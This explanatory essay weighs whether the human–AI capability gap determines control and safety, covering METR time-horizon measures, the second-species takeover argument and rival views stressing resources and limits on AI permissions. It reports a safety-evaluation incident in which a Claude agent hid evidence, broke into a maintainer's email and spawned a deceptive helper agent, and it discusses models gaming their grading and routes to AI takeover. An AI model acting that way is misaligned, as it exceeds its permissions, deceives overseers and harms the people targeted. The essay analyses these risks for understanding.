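# Does the capability gap between humans and AI systems determine control and safety?

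## What the capability gap is, and where it stands at the end of 2026

The capability gap between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference between what people can do and what AI systems can do. At the end of 2026 the best AI systems are better than almost everyone at mathematics and many kinds of programming, while people are still better at work that calls for open-ended judgment. The balance has been shifting quickly towards AI. This has strengthened an old worry that something cleverer than humans might dominate them, just as humans dominate gorillas, apparently because humans are cleverer.

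If AI becomes more capable than people, does that alone determine who is in charge, and does it determine whether people are safe? Writers on AI often confuse these two questions, partly because ordinary speech treats a few of the words involved as near-synonyms.

### The terms

Capability means what a person or a system can do, task by task. Intelligence is the more general ability to learn, reason and plan, which helps with many tasks at once. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician, but it can't learn, reason or plan. A bright student on her first day in a restaurant kitchen can do all three, though she doesn't yet know how to make the sauce.

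Power is the ability to change what happens in the world. It comes from intelligence, but also from money, access, allies and legal standing. A tax adviser knows far more about tax than her client, but the client signs the return and can dismiss her, so she has capability without power. A child who inherits a majority of a company's votes and doesn't know how to use them is in the opposite position.

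Control here means the ability of humans to direct, correct or stop AI systems and to decide their own future. Safety means the absence of catastrophic harm to people. It is possible to have one without the other. A well-kept pet is safe but controls almost nothing about its life, and whether it stays safe depends on its owner. People in full command of an obedient AI system have control, but they could use the system to make a weapon.

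Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. It differs from incompetence, and making the system more capable does not fix it. For example, a cleaner whose pay depends on how tidy the rooms look might push everything under the beds. He does the job well by the standard that sets his pay, and a more skilful cleaner would only hide the mess better.

The rule of law is government by general, public rules that bind the powerful as well as the weak. Two tenants may pay the same modest rent, one because the landlord is kind and the other because a court will enforce her lease. If the landlord changes his mind, only the second tenant can rely on the law.

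### Levels of control

Control is usually a matter of degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom say what control is. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Its example is a farmer who commands his fields and brings in a great harvest, but goes hungry because he cannot cook. On this account, command over a thing, such as a field or an AI system, is worth having mainly because it helps people get what they want, and they can have one without the other.

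Goals also form a hierarchy, with lower ones serving higher ones, so someone can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A taxi passenger gives up control of the steering, the lane and usually the route, but still chooses the destination. If a company lets AI write all its software, there may come a time when no employee can follow the code line by line, but its managers still decide what the software is for and whether to release it. A pet dog has some control over lower goals but not higher ones. It gets its dinner and its walk fairly reliably, but its owners decide whether it will ever have puppies.

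Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to who holds it, so a system that strengthens a firm's managers may take away its staff's say. They also argue that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and that AI far below superintelligence can cause some loss of control.

What does being in control require? They list four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
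- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

A capability gap most directly affects the loop and requisite variety, because an overseer who is too slow, or who has fewer possible responses than the system has ways to go wrong, will fail. Agreement between goals is a separate requirement, and the size of the gap doesn't determine whether it is met. The definition's drawback is its breadth. Under it, a drought that ruins a harvest counts as a loss of control, and people can apparently stay in control by learning to want less. For the question about AI, it therefore helps to ask separately about both halves of the narrower meaning, command over the systems and a say over the future.

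### Why there is no single gap

The size of the gap depends on the task and on which humans and AI systems are compared. The human side might be an average adult, a specialist, a research institute, or the whole species with its libraries and tools, some of which are now AI systems. On the AI side, developers have new models before anyone else does. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, recorded its observations on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 2026, and published them almost seven weeks later. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

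Units are also a problem. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like this, because every available measure tracks something related to capability and not capability itself. If he is right, "AI improved twice as much this year as last" has no definite meaning until someone names the measure. Most of the discussion uses two measures.

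### Time horizons

The better known measure expresses an AI system's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. Written out, the curve is

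p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log t)))

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the system's predicted chance of success, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates separately for each system. The 50% horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half, which happens when log t = a/b. For an 80% horizon one reads off the shorter t at which p(t) is 0.8.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system can work unattended. Systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would. A system with a two-hour horizon may also succeed reliably at some two-hour tasks and fail reliably at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed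 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even among tasks of similar length in one field, the gap favoured the AI system on some and people on others.

In March 2025 the leading time horizon was around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled humans who took the same tests.

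The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error the size of the spread between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Counting the humans' failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its average, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes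 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

The tests also leave out most human work, which is a larger omission. METR draws its tasks mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and makes them self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The human testers are new to the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours and someone who knows the project perhaps much less. AI performance also falls substantially when people grade the whole of a system's work instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Time horizons in those fields also appeared to grow exponentially, but from different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

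*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is partly criticizing other people's extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and he concedes that Anthropic, which has released much less data, might be far ahead. Still, a thirtyfold difference is hard to explain away, and a 27-hour horizon probably doesn't mean that an AI system can do three days of an employee's work.

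### The merged index

Once every good model scores near 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a common scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits each benchmark with a logistic curve, whose difficulty and steepness it infers from the overlapping results of many models. A model's score on the index is the ability that best accounts for its benchmark results. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150 respectively. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score.

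In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its index, five points above the previous high. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the usual pace at about 14 points a year.

The index is broad, but it compares models only with other models. It has no human reference point, so it can show that AI is improving but not how far AI is above or below people. Developers can also raise their scores by training towards well-known benchmarks, and a specialised system may score low despite being excellent in its own field. Even among general-purpose models, a single score hides differences between subjects. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on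 software engineering* and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

### Who leads at what

AI matches or outperforms strong specialists at tasks where a computer can check the answer. This has been measured in programming and optimisation. In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI is strong in these areas because in reinforcement learning a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns reward, which works best where a program can easily check whether an answer is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear speed-up on three of four measures,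 all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on the fourth, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

People outperform AI systems on tasks where success is hard to define or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from METR's November update. Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

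Results are similar for ordinary office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had roughly the briefing a new hire would get, its own workspace and one attempt. The best did well on coding and data analysis but fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two November leaders and four other models, and again none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Top human players also still outperform models at the strategy game Slay the Spire, winning an estimated 85% of runs on the hardest setting, compared with 20% for the best model. Six months earlier, however, the models had struggled to win on the easiest setting.

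Any list of human strengths may soon be out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Convergence, the period in which AI capabilities approach and then pass human ones, is already over for some tasks and has barely begun for others.

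People also have power that is distinct from capability and that no test of ability measures. They own the data centres and power stations, courts recognise their property and contracts, and they can vote and do physical work. A model that gains ten points on a capability index doesn't acquire any of this power as a result, though it may become better at getting it.

People draw four different conclusions from this uneven picture: the more capable side will end up in control; resources and access matter more than intelligence; the AI's goals determine the outcome, whatever the gap; and law and trade can keep the peace between parties of very unequal ability.

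## The view that the more capable side ends up in control

The idea that cleverer machines would end up in charge is nearly as old as the computer. In a 1951 talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip people. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

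The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the machines to a rival species, which Turing had not done, in a 2015 talk that AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes. He asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had never switched humanity off, when they certainly had reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. He took little comfort from computers' off switches because he thought a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more intelligent than any person, would do this better than we do.

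The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the comparison the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now live or die largely by human decisions. The problem is whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines, which is a question about control rather than safety.

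The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) developed the comparison into a full argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does about as well as people on a wide range of tasks. Ngo worried that AI would become better than people at the tasks by which people keep control of the world. If it then didn't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He called this the second species argument.

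### The argument in four steps

Stripped down, it runs as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals because of their greater cognitive ability.
2. The edge that gave them this position was small.
3. AI will gain a comparable or larger edge over humans.
4. So humans will lose control to AI.

AI Impacts, a research group, gives a similar list that leaves out the claim about a small edge and adds that the future will lose most of its value. That loss of value doesn't follow from a loss of control alone. Gorillas lost control of their forests to people, but how many gorillas survive depends on what people want from the forests.

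The same page lists three objections to the idea that cognitive ability explains human dominance. First, elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. Second, a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but doesn't dominate anyone. Third, humans may owe their position more to culture, the knowledge they store and pass on, than to individual brains. Whether they do depends partly on what apes and children can do.

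The calculator is the easiest counterexample to answer, since the argument concerns general ability and a calculator has none. One might still object that nobody can define general ability exactly. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that something about human brains gave humans, rather than chimpanzees, control over the planet's fate. General ability can have such effects even if nobody can define it exactly, just as a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry.

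The example of elephants is harder to dismiss. It suggests that extra intelligence makes little difference to which species dominates until a species can do certain things, such as plan together and build on what earlier generations learned. People can already do those things. If human dominance came from crossing that threshold, an AI that also crossed it would only match us in that respect, and would need some further advantage to end up in control.

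### How small was the edge?

The claim that the edge was small matters because it bears on how far AI would have to surpass humans to cause trouble. People might safely build systems somewhat smarter than themselves if control requires an enormous advantage. But if a modest advantage is enough, the danger begins soon after AI passes human ability, even if AI never becomes vastly more capable than people.

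Bostrom argued that a small edge can have large effects by comparing the brain of Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered about 200 symbols, with that of the physicist Edward Witten. Witten's brain is larger and perhaps wired a little differently, but otherwise basically the same. Humans and apes shared an ancestor only about 250,000 generations ago, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so the differences can't be very complicated. Yet these relatively minor changes took our ancestors from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles.

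This is good evidence that a small biological change in a brain can have huge effects, but the difference between what Kanzi and Witten could do was vast. An adult English speaker knows perhaps 20,000 words, a hundred times as many as Kanzi had symbols. Bostrom's comparison therefore gives us reason to think that a minor improvement in the design of an AI system might produce a very large gap in capability. It gives much less reason to think that a slight lead in capability produces control. For example, politicians set the science budget, even though Witten is presumably much better than most of them at abstract reasoning.

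A slight lead could matter a great deal if it grew by itself. Ngo poses the question like this: if an AI's intelligence rises by some amount δ, does the best successor it can design improve by more than δ or by less? Suppose each gain is r times the one before. The total gain is then

δ + rδ + r²δ + r³δ + …

If r is one half, the gains fade and the total never exceeds 2δ. If r is 1.2, ten rounds give about 26δ and the next round adds more than any before it. Ngo thinks there is a strong case that progress will eventually become much faster, because an AI can use its gains to improve hardware and algorithms, whereas humans could never use the gains from agriculture to enlarge their brains. He is much less sure when this will happen, and the feedback might make little difference until AI systems are already superintelligent. He also gives reasons to doubt a sudden jump: many teams are competing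 for the same improvements, the supply of computing power grows fairly smoothly, and chess programs improved steadily for decades.

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI helps with the research. This is consistent with such feedback, but it does not show whether r is above or below one.

### What the comparison leaves out

In a 2024 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, reduces the second species argument to two lines: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that's scary. He likes the argument for prompting the right intuition, but says it is "very far from airtight logic".

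One problem with this view is that capability doesn't automatically lead to control. Ngo imagines a modern person dropped into the Stone Age with nothing but modern knowledge, and very much doubts that this person could take over the world, despite knowing far more than anyone else alive. The visitor could be in only one place at a time, couldn't send messages quickly, might die of an infected cut, and would have no factories.

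Another problem is motive, because knowing that one side is more capable isn't enough to know whether it will harm or help the other. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Bostrom's fable of sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant, which presumably ends badly for the sparrows. The essay accepts that AI might be our owl, but points out that many pairs of species benefit each other, and says we have to ask which relationship is more likely. Animal comparisons also tend to hide the fact that people train AI systems and can try to shape what they want, though they may not succeed. Gorillas had no such influence over what kind of creature humans would become.

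Ngo adds premises to fill these gaps. In the final version of his argument, people build AIs much more intelligent than themselves. These AIs are autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals, and those goals are misaligned with what people want. The AIs then gain control of humanity's future through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination. Ngo says the likelihood of this last step depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are thinking, how tightly people restrict them, and how well people cooperate.

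Carlsmith makes a similar but longer argument of his own in the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He adds that people will have strong incentives to build AI agents, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to use. In his argument, some of the misaligned agents then seek power on a scale that disempowers humanity.

Each added premise makes the argument more explicit but also gives it another way to fail. For illustration, if someone thought each of Ngo's four claims was 80% likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all four were true would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Ngo's conclusion ranks his confidence in the claims without giving numbers. He is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI, then that misaligned autonomous AI would gain control, then that the goals would be misaligned,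 and least confident that the systems would be agents with large-scale goals. So a leading defender of the second species argument finds the step from capability to control easier to accept than the claims about AI's goals. He makes the same point about human history, where intelligence was not enough without what he calls a "relentless drive to survive and thrive".

### Speed, copies and numbers

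The visitor to the Stone Age fails mainly because there is only one of him. But developers spend far more computing power on training an AI system than on running it, so once they have trained it they can run many copies. Ngo thinks a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack enough hardware to run thousands of duplicates. He says "second species" would then be a better description than "a single AGI".

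His essay *AGIs as collectives* attributes humans' victory over the chimpanzees to culture, which made millions of humans together far more intelligent than any one of them. No single human was ever clever enough to take over the world. The objection about culture therefore becomes part of the argument, since copies of an AI system could also divide up work and share what they learn, probably faster than people can. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues similarly in his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat us if there were enough of them and they acted together against us.

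A rough headcount shows how quickly the numbers grow. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a system that is about as able as a skilled employee. Each works five times as fast as a person and never stops. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so the copies do the work of

1,000,000 × 5 × (8,760 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 22 million full-time staff.

There are about ten times as many copies as Walmart, the world's largest private employer, has employees, and no copy is smarter than the people who built it.

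Ngo's own example depends more on speed. In Daniel Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo imagines 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists thinking 1,000 times as fast as normal, with computers sped up to match. Together they would do 10 million person-years of thinking in a year, and each would do five centuries' worth in six months. Five centuries ago, Copernicus had not yet published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

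Ngo concedes that these scientists would have trouble engaging with the outside world, and this matters more than one might expect. Cells grow and concrete sets at their usual pace however fast anyone thinks. If a fraction f of a project can't go any faster, and the rest goes s times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If s is 1,000 and a tenth of the work stays at normal speed, the overall speedup is just under 10. If only a hundredth does, it is about 91. Fast thinkers would gain most in fields such as mathematics and software, where little has to wait for the physical world. Even the smaller speedup would transform research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, such as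 how to handle new weapons or the risk of AI-backed dictatorship, with little time for each. They could lose much of their say over the future this way even if every AI system followed its instructions.

The argument from numbers has other weaknesses. Copies of one system share its blind spots, and a million copies of a mediocre chess player would probably lose to the world champion however long they conferred. AI copies also need chips and electricity, which people currently own, and they have to act together. Ngo expects a group of AIs to be less single-minded than one AI of equal ability because its members may have different goals, though competition between them could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour. Humans are no more united, and a reader who commented on Ngo's discussion of control asked where the "us" in "us versus the AIs" comes from. The reader thought people would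 very likely enlist AIs against each other and give those AIs extra resources and freedom in order to win.

In some of the scenarios Ngo finds most compelling, companies and institutions gradually hand over decisions to AIs, because the AIs are better at making them, until people could no longer recover if the systems failed together. In other scenarios, one AI invents something that gives it a decisive advantage. Ngo also notes that taking over the world is very hard, and that powerful people usually respond when they see their position slipping.

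Even if AI systems could do far more thinking than humanity, that would not settle how dangerous they would be. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay on LessWrong, imagines billions of computer emulations of the author's friends, running at 100 times normal speed. One billion copies would do as much thinking as 100 billion people, about 12 times the number now alive. The author agrees that the copies would probably soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military ability, but uses the example to argue that a superintelligence need not kill everyone, since these copies would be decent people. The same arithmetic can therefore support fear of a takeover or appear in an argument against assuming the worst, depending on who is copied.

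### Hinton and Christiano in 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is probably the best-known defender of this view today. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports the case that he and Paul Christiano made at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Hinton asked how a relatively unintelligent human could supervise a much more intelligent system. It was like asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", he said, except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. He added that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. (He has elsewhere named an exception, a baby whose mother responds to its cries.)

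Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers. He told the audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and meaningful risks within six to 12 months.

Neither Hinton nor Christiano argues from the intelligence gap alone. Hinton says that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Both object that current training rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping, so the system may learn to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. By his account, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When humans got in its way, it hid the evidence, broke into the email of the code's maintainer, and set up a second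 agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request.

This is alarming, but it is better evidence about goals than about the capability gap, because a dishonest programmer of ordinary intelligence could have done everything on that list. The gap matters because greater capability would make such behaviour harder to catch.

Hinton had made a similar case a month earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, and thinks we have only a couple of years to adapt. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the figure unscientific and said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific. He said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that there would be no second chance after an AI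 takeover.

Huang has a point about the number, which is a personal judgement, not the output of a model. But the bus example doesn't depend on whether the risk is 10% or 5%. Rejecting the example requires arguing that the risk is very small, and the lack of a scientific estimate isn't evidence of that.

### How often people argue from the gap alone

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied how people argue about AI risk in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used a group of language models to break what each guest said into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and its premises, and then to cluster chains that relied on the same mechanism. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and had no reservations about 196.

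The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. These are some of the commonest pessimistic arguments, along with the argument from the gap:

| Argument | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence pushes humanity aside | 14 | 12 |
| Technology outruns human control | 11 | 10 |
| Self-improving AI escapes control | 10 | 10 |
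| AI makes humans obsolete and succeeds them as a species | 7 | 6 |
| The intelligence gap itself makes AI uncontrollable | 6 | 4 |

Three times as many speakers argued from misalignment as from the gap alone. Those who relied on the gap said that a vastly more intelligent being could model, predict and exploit us, and that we could not bargain with it or resist it. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the counts are small. Three quarters of the conclusions in the study also rested on at least one unstated premise, which the language models had to fill in. Some people who talk only about intelligence may therefore be assuming that the AI would be hostile or indifferent.

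Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk and found that about two thirds of their basic disagreements concerned causes and forecasts, while only 11% concerned values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what the technology can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure.

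Some optimists deny that greater intelligence leads to control. Five speakers argued that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, not intelligence, so AI would lack it because people design it. Three others said that a highly intelligent system can still be a tool, with only as much autonomy as people choose to give it.

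## The view that power depends on resources and access more than on intelligence

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, agrees that AI will become more intelligent than people but thinks people will stay in charge. In a post on Twitter, he argued that the smartest humans don't dominate the rest. He said politicians and business leaders often employ people smarter than themselves but still make the decisions, and most of their staff don't want the leader's job. LeCun expects developers to build AI that, like these advisers, is highly capable but not ambitious.

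His argument combines a claim about power with a claim about motive, but the claim about power doesn't depend on the one about motive. Even if a president's brilliant chief of staff wanted to be president, she would lack the votes, the legal authority and the loyalty of the army.

But a trusted adviser is well placed to acquire resources and access. In 1922 Joseph Stalin took what looked like an administrative job, general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, and used its control over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their posts. An AI system might gain power without scheming, because people may hand it more and more decisions to save time and money, as in Ngo's scenarios of gradual handover.

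### Keeping capability from becoming power

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They think the debate over whether people can stay in charge of AI should be about power rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people before agriculture, but accumulated knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

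Narayanan and Kapoor split the feared loss of control into two steps. Growing capability first gives AI systems power, and the powerful systems then escape control. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give the AI safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, but they want to prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems can do with those capabilities.

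For example, a company that uses an AI system to pay its invoices could let the system see only the suppliers' accounts, a restriction that security engineers call "least privilege". The company could also hold each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it, and install a circuit breaker that stops all payments if the daily total passes a limit. None of these measures requires anyone to know the system's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose that a person approve every payment, because that person would soon approve payments without reading them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

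They think market forces will often reward firms that keep control of their AI systems, and cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it.

Cars are a favourable example, though, because a crash is easy to see and people know whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is much harder to trace the harms of social media to a company's algorithms, and that market forces did not protect the public there. They also admit that letting AI handle larger jobs from end to end will be "an ever-present temptation", although they expect the risks to discourage it. That deterrent gets weaker as AI gets more reliable, because the owners of a system that has made no serious mistake in two years have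 little reason to keep its permissions narrow.

Faster AI systems add to the temptation to drop human checks. If a system takes ten hours over a task and a person takes one hour to check it, the check takes 9% of the total time. If the system does the same task in five minutes, the check takes 92%, and a firm that drops it finishes 13 times as fast. The pressure to hand over decisions may be strongest in war, but the essay explicitly leaves out military AI.

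### The limits of long-range planning

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a human teamed with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, explain why running a company or a country might be different. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can properly test a ten-year strategy in less than ten years. Barak and Edelman expect AI to far outdo people at work that can be tested in advance but to have little advantage in long-term strategy, because chance and other people's choices make the distant future hard for anyone to predict.

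Weather forecasting shows why more intelligence might not help much. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every d days, starting from e, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches L. The forecast is then useful for

d × log₂(L/e) days.

If a forecast's error doubles every two days, making the starting error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20. If politics works similarly, even a very good analyst can't predict events far into the next decade.

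Barak and Edelman also object to comparing AI with unaided humans, because an AI system with a long-term plan to take over would face people with excellent AI tools, including tools for making software more secure. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

They think it would also be hard to train an AI system to carry out very long plans by trial and error. If each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps to the reward is

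(1 − q)^H.

If q, the chance of failure at each step, is 1%, the system succeeds 37% of the time on a plan of 100 steps, but only about once in 23,000 attempts on a plan of 1,000 steps. It would therefore have almost no successful long plans to learn from. This part of the argument has held up less well. When Barak and Edelman wrote, GPT-3 was a leading model and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Now it drives much of the progress in mathematics and programming. Still, METR's 27-hour time horizon is far shorter than ten years.

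*AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), an essay by Adam Elkus in the magazine The New Atlantis, adds that other people get in the way of grand plans. When Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine, informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors what they wanted to hear, and he badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight. An AI without a body would depend on people for every physical task, and some of them would lie to it, cheat it or lose interest. Elkus doesn't think this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios, since fraudsters have the same trouble and get round it by trying thousands of people.

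One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI needs to find only one plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. Another pointed out that good scientists and engineers also think far ahead.

A deeper problem is that nobody needs a long-range plan to gain power over the long run. Poker players can't predict the cards, but better players usually end a long night with more chips. If one firm grows just 1% a week faster than an equally large rival, it will be more than 170 times as large after ten years, even if its managers never plan beyond the current week. Unpredictability makes long-range plans less useful, but it doesn't protect people from a competitor who responds to each surprise a little better than they do.

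### Skill without power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, agrees that some superhuman skills bring no power. In a 2021 written debate with Ngo, he said he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He was much more worried about AI that could design microscopic machinery, which he thought could change the global balance of power in a way a proof could not.

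Five years later, Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof by computer. The proof gave Claude no money, votes or new access.

Yudkowsky was not defending LeCun's view. According to Ngo, he thinks the gap between being very good at proving theorems and being able to influence the world is smaller than people expect. A system that can prove a harmless theorem may have abilities that are useful elsewhere. The skills that most obviously lead to power, such as leadership, diplomacy, persuasion and hacking, work on people, armies or computers.

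### Are leaders the cleverest people in the group?

Among humans, intelligence helps people become leaders, but only up to a point. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's test scores on entering the army. Members of parliament scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the average, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85. Doctors scored higher, at 1.2, but earned a third as much as those executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

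The same figures show that intelligence matters somewhat. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above average, and scores tended to rise with the size of the firm.

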